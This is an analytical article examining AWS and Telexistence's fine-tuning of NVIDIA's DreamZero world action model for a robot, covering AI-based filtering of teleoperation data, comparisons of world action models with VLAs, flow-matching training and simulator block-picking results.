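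The AI reviewer flagged 72 of the 183 episodes, or 39.3%, while human reviewers rejected 91, or 49.7%. AWS calls these results "roughly consistent" and concludes that they validate the system as a first filter. But it compares only the totals, which don't show whether the AI and the human reviewers rejected the same episodes. A program that rejected 39% of the episodes at random would have done about as well on this test.

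The totals do set limits on how far the reviewers could have agreed:

| Episodes that both rejected | Same verdict from both | Rejected by people but passed by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 72, the most possible | 164 of 183 (90%) | 19 of the 111 that the AI passed (17%) |
| About 36, as expected by chance | About 92 of 183 (50%) | About 55 of 111 (50%) |
| 0, the fewest possible | 20 of 183 (11%) | 91 of 111 (82%) |

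In the middle row, the filter is useless because about half of the recordings it passes are bad, the same share as before filtering. In the bottom row, it makes the dataset much worse.

The real figure is probably well above the middle row. Long idle periods and hands are easy to see, so an AI model that analyses video should catch many of them. AWS also traced the gap between the two totals mainly to the AI's difficulty in telling blue from purple and to anomalies that only a careful person noticed. The team almost certainly had to compare at least some episodes one by one to find this out, so it may well know the overlap. Since the totals are public, that number would be enough to work out how often the verdicts matched.

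The confusion between blue and purple could also hide some disagreement. An AI that mixes up the two colours will sometimes pass an episode with the wrong block and sometimes reject one with the right block, and these mistakes partly cancel out in the totals. The totals differ by 19 episodes, but the verdicts could have differed on many more.

AWS also does not say how many people reviewed each episode or how often they disagreed, so it is unclear how reliable their verdicts were. If two reviewers would disagree on one episode in ten, nobody should expect an AI to match either of them perfectly.

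How accurate a first filter needs to be depends on which episodes people check afterwards. If they check everything the AI passes, they watch 111 episodes instead of 183, which is 39% less work, and they can still catch the bad recordings it missed. But if nobody checks the 72 rejected episodes, any good ones among them are lost. If the AI's choices overlapped with the human reviewers' only as much as chance would predict, it would reject 36 of the 92 episodes that the reviewers accepted. Telexistence had too few good recordings of this task to lose many that way, and watching 183 short videos takes little work. The case for the filter is much stronger with tens of thousands of episodes, which no small team could watch.

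Rejecting half of the recordings is a lot, even for teleoperation. In *JoyAI-Sim* (2026), which compares several ways of making demonstrations in a simulator, about 80% of human operators' attempts were acceptable. Physical robots are harder to work with, and standards differ between teams. Telexistence's operators may also have still been getting used to a new robot or task, so the gap does not necessarily mean they were careless.

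### How much filtering helps

AWS says noisy data "measurably degrades" what a model learns, but it does not publish a measurement. It could have fine-tuned DreamZero once on all 183 episodes and once on the 92 good ones, then compared the results. It also does not say which episodes it used for training. Its evidence is indirect. The training error jumped at times when the model was learning from real recordings, and AWS took this as a sign that the data needed stricter screening.

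Other researchers have measured the effect, and it can be large. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores demonstrations using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's performance. In one test, a physical robot whose policy was trained on only the best-scoring half of the demonstrations picked up a banana in 93.3% of attempts, far more often than with a policy trained on all of them. Telexistence's reviewers also kept about half of their recordings, so a gain of this kind is at least possible for DreamZero.

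In the same test, selecting half the demonstrations with an older method, Behavior Retrieval, led to a success rate of only 20%, lower than when training on all of them. A poor filter can hurt a policy more than the bad recordings would have, because it removes useful demonstrations.

Useful demonstrations are hard to recognise by looking at them. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), intuitive measures of quality don't always match what a policy learns from, and selecting data with them sometimes works less well than selecting it at random. AWS's filter relies on such measures. It checks whether a recording looks right, without testing how the recording affects the policy. Its criteria are cruder than most, though, which may be an advantage. Few people would argue for keeping a demonstration in which the robot picks up the wrong block, but it is much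 less clear whether a slow or roundabout movement does any harm.

Many researchers now try to measure a demonstration's effect directly. *TUCO* (2026) divides recent methods into those that judge the recording itself and those that judge its value to the policy. In the first group, Hejna and colleagues (2025) looked at how closely the movements in a recording depend on the robot's situation. In the second, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the results of a policy's own attempts at the task.

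*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a method from the second group called CUPID. Engineers train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it on the task many times, and record each outcome. CUPID then estimates how much each demonstration contributed to success or failure, and the engineers retrain the policy without the harmful ones. The method judges demonstrations by their effect on task success, which is what a robot maker cares about, but it needs closed-loop tests, which the team could not run for the checkout task. The block simulator would also give CUPID little useful data, because the model trained on real recordings never succeeded there.

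A less demanding approach appeared in November. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) addresses a slightly different problem, in which a team has a few demonstrations of a new task and many more of other tasks. Adding all of the others, or a random selection of them, can lower the success rate. The method, PICKER, runs the existing policy on the new demonstrations to find where its predictions are wrong, then uses these errors, which show what the policy has yet to learn, to pick the most helpful recordings from the other tasks. PICKER trains no extra model and needs no robot, yet on three benchmarks it matched the success rates of methods that need much more computing. Telexistence could use something like it to check whether any of its 692 checkout episodes would help with the block task.

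The team could also run a fairly simple test of AWS's own filter by fine-tuning DreamZero separately on all 183 episodes, the 92 that people accepted, the 111 that the AI passed, and random selections of 92 and 111. The random selections would show how much of any difference came from having fewer recordings rather than better ones. However, all five versions might score zero until a model trained on real recordings can succeed at least occasionally in the simulator.

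## How DreamZero predicts what the robot will see and do

Telexistence could train a VLA and DreamZero on the same recordings. Both would learn which movements the operator made, but DreamZero would also learn what the cameras recorded next.

### How a VLA turns images into movements

A VLA starts as a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Engineers then attach a second network that produces movements. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues, describes a typical VLA built at the Toyota Research Institute. Its vision-language model, PaliGemma 2, condenses the camera images and the instruction into one list of numbers. The second network uses this list to generate an action chunk, a short run of movements that the robot carries out before the model produces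 the next one.

The vision-language model gives a VLA broad knowledge of objects. Ye and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. A VLA can do this because it learned what the singer looks like from the web and how to move objects from robot recordings. But it would fail to untie a shoelace if nobody had ever shown it how. Captioned photos show what a shoelace looks like, but not what happens when someone pulls it. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLA's only training signal about physics comes from the robot's actions.

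### What a world action model adds

A WAM starts instead from a video generator, which has already learned something about how things move. Engineers then train it on robot recordings to predict the robot's camera images and the movements that go with them.

*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial for roboticists, describes four ways to connect the two predictions. A model can generate the future video and then work out the movements from it, or it can base the movements on the video network's internal calculations without finishing the video. It can also generate video and movements together, as DreamZero does. Finally, engineers can use video prediction as an extra training task and leave it out when the robot acts.

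Ye and colleagues write DreamZero's task as a product of two probabilities. In plain notation:

p(video, movements | past images, instruction, joint positions)
= p(video | past images, instruction, joint positions)
× p(movements | past images, video, joint positions)

The first factor, video prediction, uses what the robot sees and the instruction to predict what the cameras will show next. The second, inverse dynamics, infers the movement that links two views. If the gripper is beside a bottle in one image and around it in the next, only a narrow range of joint movements could have taken it there.

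This split makes good use of scarce robot data. The first part can learn a lot from web videos that show no robots. The second part needs robot recordings, but much of what it learns applies to every task, because turning the elbow changes the picture in much the same way whether the robot is reaching for a bottle or a sponge.

The instruction appears only in the first factor, although strictly it belongs in both. Leaving it out of the second assumes that the instruction affects the movements only through the video. This is reasonable for picking up a bottle, since a video of the robot taking the green tea already shows which bottle to take. It is less safe for anything the cameras can't show, such as how firmly to grip a rice ball.

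### Why one network learns both

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a single network to predict both the video and the robot's movements because they believe this keeps the two more closely aligned. Some other teams train a video generator and a separate inverse-dynamics model, which must infer the movements from generated video, including any flaws in it.

Experiments in *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) partly support this choice. The researchers built several WAMs from the same components and tested them on simulated two-armed tasks. The model succeeded in about 92% of attempts when the part that produced movements could read the video part's internal calculations during training, and in about 87% when it could not. A version with a separate inverse-dynamics model succeeded in 88%.

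However, the 92% came from a model with two sets of parameters, one for video and one for movements, which exchanged information at every layer. A model that processed both with the same parameters, which is closer to DreamZero's design, reached only 85.5%. These models were less than half DreamZero's size, so the result might not hold for a larger one. Still, it suggests that the important thing is for the two predictions to share information, which they can do without sharing a network.

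### From camera images to 1.6 seconds of movement

NVIDIA built DreamZero on the video generator Wan2.1 and made few changes to it, to preserve what it had learned from the web. NVIDIA added small components that convert joint positions and movements into a form the video network can process, and another that converts the network's output back into movements. During training, it adjusted the video network and these additions but did not change the components that process text and compress images.

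The model takes in recent camera images, the written instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints. From these it generates one chunk of 1.6 seconds. On the AgiBot G1, a chunk contains 48 movement steps and eight images. The network works on a much smaller, compressed version of the images.

The robot carries out the movements while its cameras record what happens. The software then replaces the predicted images with the real ones, and the model generates the next chunk from these. If the model predicted that the gripper would close around a bottle but the bottle slipped, the next prediction starts from a picture of the slipped bottle.

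An ordinary video generator lacks this advantage because it extends a clip from its own earlier output, so a small distortion can grow until the scene no longer makes sense. Ye and colleagues say that using real images eliminates this kind of compounding error. The kind that affects imitation learning remains. The cameras will accurately show that the robot has strayed from the demonstrations, but the model may still predict poor actions from there.

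DreamZero can use up to 6.6 seconds of past video. This helps when an arm briefly hides an object, but a checkout robot would need a separate record of whether it scanned an item ten seconds ago. Ye and colleagues did not test tasks that require memory.

### How the model learns to remove noise

The formula for behaviour cloning in the previous section can fail when operators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach around a can on the left and half on the right, a model that minimises the squared difference from all of them will aim for the average and hit the can.

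DreamZero avoids this with flow matching, in which the model starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a plausible movement. Different random numbers can lead to different movements, so the model can go left or right without averaging the two. To train it, the computer takes a recorded value and mixes it with noise:

x(t) = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀

Here x₁ is the clean recorded value, x₀ is random noise, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At t = 0 there is only noise, and at t = 1 only the recording. The model has to predict the velocity, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the clean value:

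v = x₁ − x₀

For example, suppose one joint has a recorded value of 0.8, on a scale the software has adjusted to make all joints comparable. If the random noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, the mixed value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the target velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2.

The model gets the −0.1 and the value of t, but not the two numbers that were mixed. A clean value of 0.2 and noise of −0.2 would also give −0.1, with a velocity of only 0.4. The model has to use the camera images, the instruction and the other joints to choose between such possibilities. If the bottle is far away, a large movement is more likely.

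The training objective, or loss, measures how far the predicted velocity is from the target:

loss = average of w(t) · ‖u(x(t); past chunks, instruction, joint positions, t) − v‖²

The function u is the network, and w(t) weights some noise levels more than others. In DreamZero, x contains all the movements in a chunk and the compressed video, so an error in predicting either increases the loss. If the model predicted a velocity of 1.0 for the joint in the example, that joint would contribute a squared error of 0.04 before weighting. The average covers many recordings, random noise samples and values of t.

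When the robot acts, the model has no recording to start from, so it begins with pure noise. It predicts a velocity, moves the values a small step in that direction and repeats. If its predictions were perfect, four equal steps would take the joint in the example from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8. In its basic form, DreamZero takes 16 steps.

Lin and colleagues also train their VLA with flow matching, but they apply it only to the movements. DreamZero applies it to the video as well, with the same t for both, so the images and the movements become clear together. AWS's phrase about a robot that can imagine before it acts is therefore slightly misleading, because DreamZero doesn't finish generating the video before it starts on the movements.

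### NVIDIA's robot experiments

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on AgiBot G1 robots. They used two versions of each VLA: one that, like DreamZero, had no earlier robot training, and one that had already learned from thousands of hours of recordings from various robots. They then trained all the models on the same set of about 500 hours of AgiBot data.

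The first group of tests covered ten tasks that appeared in this data, including putting fruit on a plate, wiping up a spill, placing a pen in a holder and folding a shirt. Each model attempted each task eight times, spread across four robots, making 80 attempts in all, with new surroundings and objects. A second group of 80 attempts covered ten tasks that were not in the data, such as ironing, painting with a brush and untying shoelaces. Ye and colleagues counted a task as new only if it needed a different motion, as folding socks did, but not folding a shirt of another colour.

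On the familiar tasks, DreamZero's average task progress was 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On the new tasks, it was 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. The VLAs without earlier robot training scored close to zero in both groups. DreamZero's results varied a lot between new tasks, averaging 85.7% for taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2% for shaking hands.

Task progress gives partial credit, so 62.2% doesn't mean that DreamZero completed 62 tasks out of 100. A robot that picks up the right object and then drops it may score half a point for progress, but it has not succeeded. Ye and colleagues published both measures for another test, in which a single-armed Franka robot tried 20 new tasks twice each:

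| Model | Average task progress | Success rate | Completed attempts out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 22.5% | 9 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 12.5% | 5 |
| π0.5 | 33% | 7.5% | 3 |

DreamZero got about halfway through the average task but finished fewer than one in four. Which VLA is better also depends on the measure. The success rate is more useful for a shop, because someone still has to finish the job if a robot gets a bottle only halfway into the bag. DreamZero succeeded in only four more attempts than GR00T and six more than π0.5, which could be partly luck. The 45% that AWS reports for Telexistence's block task is also a success rate, so it can't be compared with the 62.2%.

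On the AgiBot, the gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it is harder to tell how much the design of the test contributed. NVIDIA had collected its varied recordings expecting a WAM to learn from them better than a VLA would. The results support that expectation, but many VLA developers would have collected different data.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether DreamZero won only because it was bigger. They built VLAs of similar size, trained them for a shorter time on the varied data and tested them on easy pick-and-place tasks. The VLAs made no progress, often hovering near an object without touching it. A DreamZero with the same shortened training got 50% of the way. This rules out size as the main explanation. But VLAs can pick things up, since Telexistence's robot uses one to bag shopping. Their score of zero is therefore stronger evidence that they learn poorly from this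 kind of data than that they work poorly in general.

### Failures that began in the predicted video

According to Ye and colleagues, most of DreamZero's failures began when the model predicted a video of the wrong events, which the robot then carried out. In one case, the robot was told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The predicted video showed it passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot did that instead. In another, the robot should have opened an oven before picking up the bread. It picked up the bread first, as in its video, and got stuck at the closed door holding the bread.

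Ye and colleagues don't say how many failures they sorted this way, but the finding is useful for repairing such a robot. When a VLA reaches for the wrong bottle, it outputs only a list of joint movements, so an engineer has to guess what went wrong. DreamZero's video can show whether the model chose the wrong bottle or chose the right one and moved badly. This also gives Telexistence's team a good reason to review the generated videos, although a convincing video doesn't guarantee correct movements on a robot the model has only just learned to control.

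If most failures come from the video, a better video generator should improve the robot's performance. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a version of DreamZero with 5 billion parameters got 21% of the way through easy tasks, compared with 50% for the full-size model. The smaller model was more likely to predict physically implausible events. NVIDIA has since released a new base model, Cosmos 3, which learned from 348 million videos of real-world motion and 8 million samples of actions, according to *Beyond VLAs*, NVIDIA's argument for WAMs.

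### After training on a single task

A shop needs a robot that does a few jobs very reliably, and the shop can collect demonstrations of those jobs. In its closest test to this situation, NVIDIA trained each model further on shirt folding, fruit packing and table clearing, one task at a time. It then tested each model ten times on each task, in a place where the model had not been trained.

DreamZero was clearly better than the best VLAs at packing fruit into a bag and about equal to them on the other two tasks. Ye and colleagues put its average lead across the three at 10%, compared with a more than twofold lead before this extra training.

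This is likely because DreamZero's main strength is coping with things the demonstrations did not cover. That matters less once a VLA has dozens of hours of demonstrations of one task, so the two models could perform similarly at a narrow job such as picking up a bottle at a till. But of the three tasks, fruit packing is the most like bagging shopping, because the robot has to put objects of different shapes into a bag. With three tasks and ten attempts at each, it is hard to say which result would apply to a convenience store.

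### Comparisons by other researchers

NVIDIA's headline result suggests that WAMs cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Other groups have tested this during 2026, mostly in simulation, and they disagree.

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, tested models on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm that varies the scene in seven ways, such as moving the camera, changing the lighting or rewording the instruction. Cosmos-Policy, a WAM, succeeded in 82.2% of attempts after its base video model was trained directly on 185 demonstrations of the tasks. π0.5 could match the WAMs on some tasks, but only after much more varied robot training. This makes WAMs attractive to a team building a model from scratch, but it matters less to a company like Telexistence, which can start with a model of either type that someone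 else has already trained.

Wang and colleagues compared results from eight simulated benchmarks and found no substantial overall gap between the two families. WAMs did better when the test resembled the training data, and VLAs did better when it differed, which is nearly the opposite of NVIDIA's finding. On LIBERO-Plus, the best VLA they list reached 89.0% and the best WAM 83.4%. Scores varied much more within each family, with the lowest VLA at 53.6% and the lowest WAM at 51.5%, so a buyer can infer little about how well a model works from its family.

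Success also depends on the type of disturbance. Wang and colleagues' own WAM succeeded in 97.0% of attempts when only the lighting changed, but in 33.8% when the camera moved. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports that another WAM, LingBot-VA, had a success rate of 53.1% with a changed background, compared with 94.6% for π0.5, but did better than π0.5 when the robot started in an unusual position. A model that predicts images in detail may be more affected by visual changes that are irrelevant to the task. Shops redecorate for every season and customers stand in the background, so Telexistence would want to test for this.

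WAMs did better in Wang and colleagues' tests on real robots. Their model completed 99 of 120 single-arm attempts and LingBot-VA completed 93, compared with 66 for π0.5. The tasks included stacking blocks and putting things in a drawer. As with NVIDIA's tests, the winning model belonged to the team that ran the comparison.

Only two of the comparisons outside NVIDIA's paper include DreamZero itself, and π0.5 did slightly better in both. Both use RoboLab, a simulated benchmark in which a single arm sorts, stacks and moves objects. On NVIDIA's leaderboard, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts and DreamZero in 25.7%, over 1,200 attempts each. GR00T N1.6 reached 7.2%. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that NVIDIA staff run these tests, so a bias against DreamZero is unlikely. Galbot, the company behind the robot-run shops in Hong Kong, tested the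 models on ten of the RoboLab tasks for *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). π0.5 succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts and DreamZero in 17.

These are effectively ties. DreamZero learned from real video, so the simulator's artificial look may have hurt its scores. But NVIDIA says RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with those from a benchmark on real robots, so the simulator probably isn't the whole explanation. Newer models of both kinds have also passed DreamZero on the leaderboard, including a VLA called BiMind v0.5 at 49.2% and a WAM called Praxis-1 at 46.2%.

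Galbot also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which looked at the images and chose the robot's movements itself, without a VLA or a WAM. It succeeded in 49 of the 50 attempts. It did much worse on harder two-armed tasks, completing 26% by itself and 48% when it supervised π0.5 and occasionally corrected it. It also chose each movement far too slowly for a busy till. Still, a general model that supervises a faster policy may be more useful to a shop than a VLA or a WAM alone.

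### The case for VLAs

Telexistence has good reasons to keep working on its VLA. A convenience store sells thousands of products, and recognising them is what a vision-language model does best. This fits RoboLab's results on tasks that depend on colour, size or the meaning of an object's name, where the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 23.8% of attempts and DreamZero in 17.5%. That difference is probably not due to chance. DreamZero was slightly ahead, with 26.4% compared with 21.8%, on tasks that depend more on how to handle an object, such as stacking or turning it. Telexistence's block task required the robot to pick out a colour, which suits a VLA.

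Better training can also fix some of the weaknesses that WAM developers point to in VLAs. Lin and colleagues trained 89 VLAs on different mixtures of data and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. Adding images with text, or recordings from other robots, helped the VLAs cope with changed surroundings, new tasks and new instructions, but their performance on familiar tasks stayed about the same. This training also helped a policy learn long jobs, such as packing items into a string bag, from 200 demonstrations each.

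Training on robot recordings alone, by contrast, made the vision-language model lose some of what it had learned about images and words. This may have put the VLAs at a disadvantage in NVIDIA's comparison, since NVIDIA trained them further on the same robot data as DreamZero. A VLA developer would probably have mixed in other material, which might have narrowed the 35-percentage-point gap but seems unlikely to have closed it.

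VLAs are also smaller and faster. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every WAM took at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to produce a prediction.

WAMs have one advantage that success rates don't measure. In simulations, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that they often moved the target object more steadily towards its goal and disturbed the objects around it less. That would be useful on a crowded counter, where a robot can bag the right bottle but knock over another. The study can't show that predicting the future caused the improvement, because the models also differed in other ways.

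The evidence gives no strong reason to expect DreamZero to beat a well-trained VLA in a shop with a fixed set of jobs and plenty of demonstrations. The case for DreamZero is stronger where demonstrations are few or the robot often meets something new.

### Whether the robot has to generate video while it acts

Generating video takes most of a WAM's computing time, and the robot never uses the pictures themselves. Several groups have therefore asked whether a WAM could learn from video prediction in training and then skip it while controlling the robot. The developers of a model called Fast-WAM concluded that it could. *MV-WAM* (2026) reports their finding that the main benefit comes from what the network learns in training, not from predicting the future during the task.

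Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested this with two versions of one model. They had the same video base, the same training data and the same amount of training. In one, the part that produces movements could use the developing prediction of the future. In the other, it could use only the current image. The table shows how often each succeeded in simulation:

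| Test | With a predicted future | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| The same tasks with disturbances | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, with no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, with video but no recorded movements | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The prediction made almost no difference on familiar tasks, which explains why Fast-WAM could do without it. It helped in every other test, and success on new tasks that the model had seen only on video depended almost entirely on the prediction.

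The model didn't need a finished video, however. Zhou and colleagues stopped the video part after the first of its ten steps, when the future images were still pure noise, and held its internal calculations fixed while the model worked out the movements. This kept almost all of the benefit, as the other nine steps improved the success rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. Apparently, the network works out roughly where things are heading in the first step, which is enough to plan the movements, and the remaining steps mostly add visual detail.

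Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to work this way from the start. It succeeded in 79.5% of attempts with disturbances, a higher rate than either of the other two, and ran 3.8 times as fast as the version that generates full video. *iWAM* (2026) also uses a single pass through the video network. *GlanceWAM* (2026) still generates a view of about three seconds ahead, but only occasionally, in a slower process that runs alongside the faster one controlling the robot.

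This also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation for why VLAs did better in unfamiliar conditions. They argue that errors build up as a WAM predicts further into the future. But Fast-WAM, one of their main examples, doesn't predict the future while it acts. It scored 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 74.1% for a similar VLA, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it did badly partly because it didn't predict while acting. Their own model scored 79.5% on the same benchmark, higher than that VLA, though the two teams' set-ups may have differed.

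Wang and colleagues also tried letting the video become clear before the movements, but this did not help. The model worked best when both became clear at the same rate, as they do in DreamZero.

DreamZero might lose accuracy if it skipped most of its video. It is nearly three times the size of the video model that Zhou and colleagues used, and Ye and colleagues found that cutting its steps made it noticeably worse unless they retrained it to work with fewer. Engineers would also lose their best clue to why the robot reached for the wrong bottle. Telexistence could avoid this by generating the full video when testing or investigating a failure, and leaving it unfinished while a customer is waiting.

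## Fitting the model to a new robot and testing it

In NVIDIA's main tests, DreamZero controlled types of robot it had been trained on, but it had not been trained on the TX-G2. The team started from the version trained on the AgiBot G1, the most suitable one available, so every experiment also tested whether the model could adapt to a different body.

### What changes from one robot to another

DreamZero receives a robot's posture as a list of numbers and outputs movements as another list. LoongForge's training guide specifies at least 20 numbers for an AgiBot robot's posture and 22 for each movement. For the single arm in the simulated LIBERO tasks, it specifies eight and seven. The small components that convert these numbers for the video network therefore have to fit each robot. RLinf's *DreamZero Supervised Fine-Tuning and Franka Real-World Deployment*, a guide to training the model,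 warns that adding a new robot type can mean starting its converter from random values. AWS does not say whether the team did this or reused the G1's converter.

The numbers also have to mean the same thing. Before training, software rescales each joint's angles, often using the lowest and highest values in the recordings. Suppose an elbow moved between 0.4 and 1.2 radians (a radian is about 57 degrees). On a scale from 0 to 1, an angle of 0.8 becomes 0.5. If another robot measures its elbow from a different zero point and reports −0.5 for a similar posture, the same rule gives −1.125, far outside the range the model was trained on. When training error is unusually high, RLinf recommends checking that the statistics used for rescaling match the dataset.

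When the new robot's arms are a different length, the same joint angles put its hand in a different place, so the model has to relearn which movements produce which changes in the picture. Ye and colleagues expect robots with more joints to need more data for this, because the joints can move in more combinations.

The two robots' cameras are at least similar, with one on the head and one at each hand, but their height and angle may differ. Yin and colleagues measured how much such differences affect VLAs in a simulated pick-and-place test. Moving the cameras lowered π0.5's score from 0.75 to 0.58, and starting the robot in a different pose lowered it to 0.49. Changing the background and lighting lowered it by only 0.04. These tests changed one thing at a time on a robot the policy had already been trained on, whereas switching to a new robot can change the cameras, the pose and the arms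 together.

### What the team trained

AWS calls its method "action-head full-parameter training". This sounds like a small job, because in many VLAs the action head is a fairly small network that turns the vision-language model's output into movements, and engineers can train it without changing the rest of the model.

In DreamZero's code, the action head is most of the model. According to the documentation, the action head contains the large network that generates both video and movements, as well as the parts that compress images and convert joint angles. The rest of the model only prepares information such as the written instruction. The team therefore probably adjusted nearly all of the 14 billion parameters, as NVIDIA did in its own training.

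LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less computing power because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of corrections to them. KyleZ0906, in *DreamZero LIBERO LoRA*, trained about 108 million of 16.5 billion parameters this way, or less than 1%. MinghaoFu, in *RLWF*, published a LoRA version of DreamZero that takes up about 217 MB and a fully trained one of about 47 GB. Ye and colleagues tried LoRA and got worse results, so full training was a sensible choice for Telexistence. Full training is also why the team needed a server with eight B200 chips. For simulation and running the finished model, it used cheaper servers with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 chips.

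NVIDIA added full fine-tuning to its public code on 20 February 2026, only about six weeks before the team started. At that point, the code page for DreamZero still listed a training script for new robots and support for Genie Sim as "coming soon", so the team may have had to build some of this itself.

The training runs were short. AWS mentions runs of 1,000 and 2,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it processes a batch of examples. Ye and colleagues used 50,000 steps per fine-tuning task. *DreamZero β Epoch 4 checkpoint* adapted the AgiBot version to a robot with six joints per arm instead of seven, using 35,000 steps. Its training error fell from 0.200 after 2,000 steps to 0.098 after 12,000. The data and batch sizes differed, but Telexistence's team probably stopped at an early stage of training.

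RLinf's results show how much the number of steps can matter. It trained a smaller DreamZero with 5 billion parameters on simulated tasks and tested saved versions of it in 512 attempts each:

| Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 7.8% |
| 6,000 | 66.4% |
| 9,000 | 89.1% |
| 12,000 | 88.5% |
| 15,000 | 66.6% |
| 18,000 | 96.7% |
| 21,000 | 90.4% |

This model appears to have started from a video generator with no robot training, so it would have needed more training steps than Telexistence's. But late in training, its success rate also fell by 22 percentage points and then rose by 30, changes far too large to be chance with 512 attempts. If a team tests only one saved version from each training run, the result may depend on when each version was saved.

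### Thirty minutes of data for the YAM robot

NVIDIA has adapted DreamZero to a new robot with much less data than Telexistence had. Ye and colleagues further trained the AgiBot version on 55 recordings of 11 tasks, about 30 minutes in total, from a two-armed robot called YAM. Afterwards, the robot could follow instructions involving objects not in the recordings, such as pumpkins, teddy bears and cup noodles. Ye and colleagues give no success rate for this test, so it shows that the adaptation worked to some extent but not how reliably.

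They suggest two reasons why so little data was enough. YAM and the G1 look similar, as both have two arms that end in simple grippers. The model could also already predict what should happen in the video, so it only had to learn which of the new robot's movements would produce it. Most of the remaining failures again began in the predicted video.

Another experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the YAM to the AgiBot. Adding 20 minutes of YAM video, without recorded joint movements, raised the AgiBot's average progress on nine new tasks from 38.3% to 55.4%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 9.5 percentage points, so part of the gain could be luck, but the result fits the idea that video of one robot can help a model control another that looks similar.

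Telexistence had 183 recordings of a single block task, while NVIDIA had 55 recordings of YAM across 11 tasks. If Ye and colleagues are right that variety helps a model learn how movements change the picture, Telexistence's larger set may be less useful. NVIDIA also tested its model on the physical YAM. Telexistence's team tested in a simulator, so a model trained on real recordings had to adapt to a new robot and a simulated environment at the same time.

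An independent adaptation to YAM, robocurve's *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2* from August 2026, gives a better idea of the cost. It used LoRA and 5,145 episodes of tasks such as moving blocks and packing boxes. The main training run took about 78 hours on eight B200 chips and cost an estimated $3,900. Each step took about 23 seconds, so 2,000 steps would take about 13 hours. Full training has different demands, but the comparison suggests that Telexistence's team could have afforded longer runs. Time was probably the tighter limit, because the team had to reserve the chips in blocks and have a demonstration ready for Boston.

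### Picking blocks in the simulator

For the block task, the team trained DreamZero on simulated demonstrations and tested it in the same simulator, Genie Sim 3.0. During a test, Genie Sim exchanges camera images and movements with a server running the model until the virtual robot completes the task or runs out of time.

The team compared four versions, which differed in the number of training steps, the joints the model controlled and the demonstrations used. AWS gives success rates for two versions trained on simulated data. One trained for 2,000 steps on demonstrations of picking and succeeded in 35% of its attempts. The best version succeeded in 45%, although it had trained only on demonstrations of placing a block.

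AWS found this surprising and suggests that placing involves a richer set of movements, which also help with picking. A simpler explanation may be that the placing demonstrations also showed how to pick up a block. The robot would have had to pick it up first if the demonstrations began with the block on the table, but AWS does not say where they began. The team also varied the number of steps and the choice of joints, so either could have caused the difference.

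The difference may also be due to chance. AWS doesn't give the number of attempts. If it did not round the percentages, the smallest number that could produce both is 20, with nine successes for one version and seven for the other. The 95% confidence intervals, or the ranges of true success rates that would fit such results, would then be about 26–66% and 18–57%. With 20 attempts each, two models that both had a true success rate of 40% would differ by at least two successes in about six out of ten comparisons.

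With 100 attempts per model, the intervals would still overlap, at 36–55% and 26–45%. The team would need about 180 attempts per model for a gap of ten percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Simulated attempts are easy to run, so it could have run that many. Until someone runs them, there is little reason to collect placing demonstrations to teach picking.

The best available comparison for the 45% comes from the simulator's developers, Yin and colleagues, who fine-tuned four VLAs for Genie Sim tasks and tested them on an AgiBot G2. On pick_block_color, a task with the same name as Telexistence's, ACoT-VLA scored 0.96, π0.5 scored 0.87, GR00T N1.7 scored 0.80 and the older π0 scored 0.49.

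These scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) score this kind of task by averaging two stages, choosing the right object and lifting it. A policy that always chose correctly would get 0.5 from the first stage and could get the rest only by lifting the object. If Yin and colleagues scored the task this way, π0.5 must have lifted the block in at least 74% of its attempts, GR00T N1.7 in at least 60% and ACoT-VLA in at least 92%.

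By this measure, 45% is low. The VLAs may have had many more demonstrations and longer training, so this comparison can't replace a direct one, which AWS did not publish. But it shows that the task is well within the ability of current policies, and that DreamZero had a lot of room to improve.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to the TX-G2. AWS presents it as evidence that DreamZero can adapt from the G1 to Telexistence's robot, but Yin and colleagues list only AgiBot's G1 and G2 as robots the simulator supports, and AWS does not mention adding a virtual TX-G2. If the team used one of AgiBot's robots, the 45% measures adaptation to that robot.

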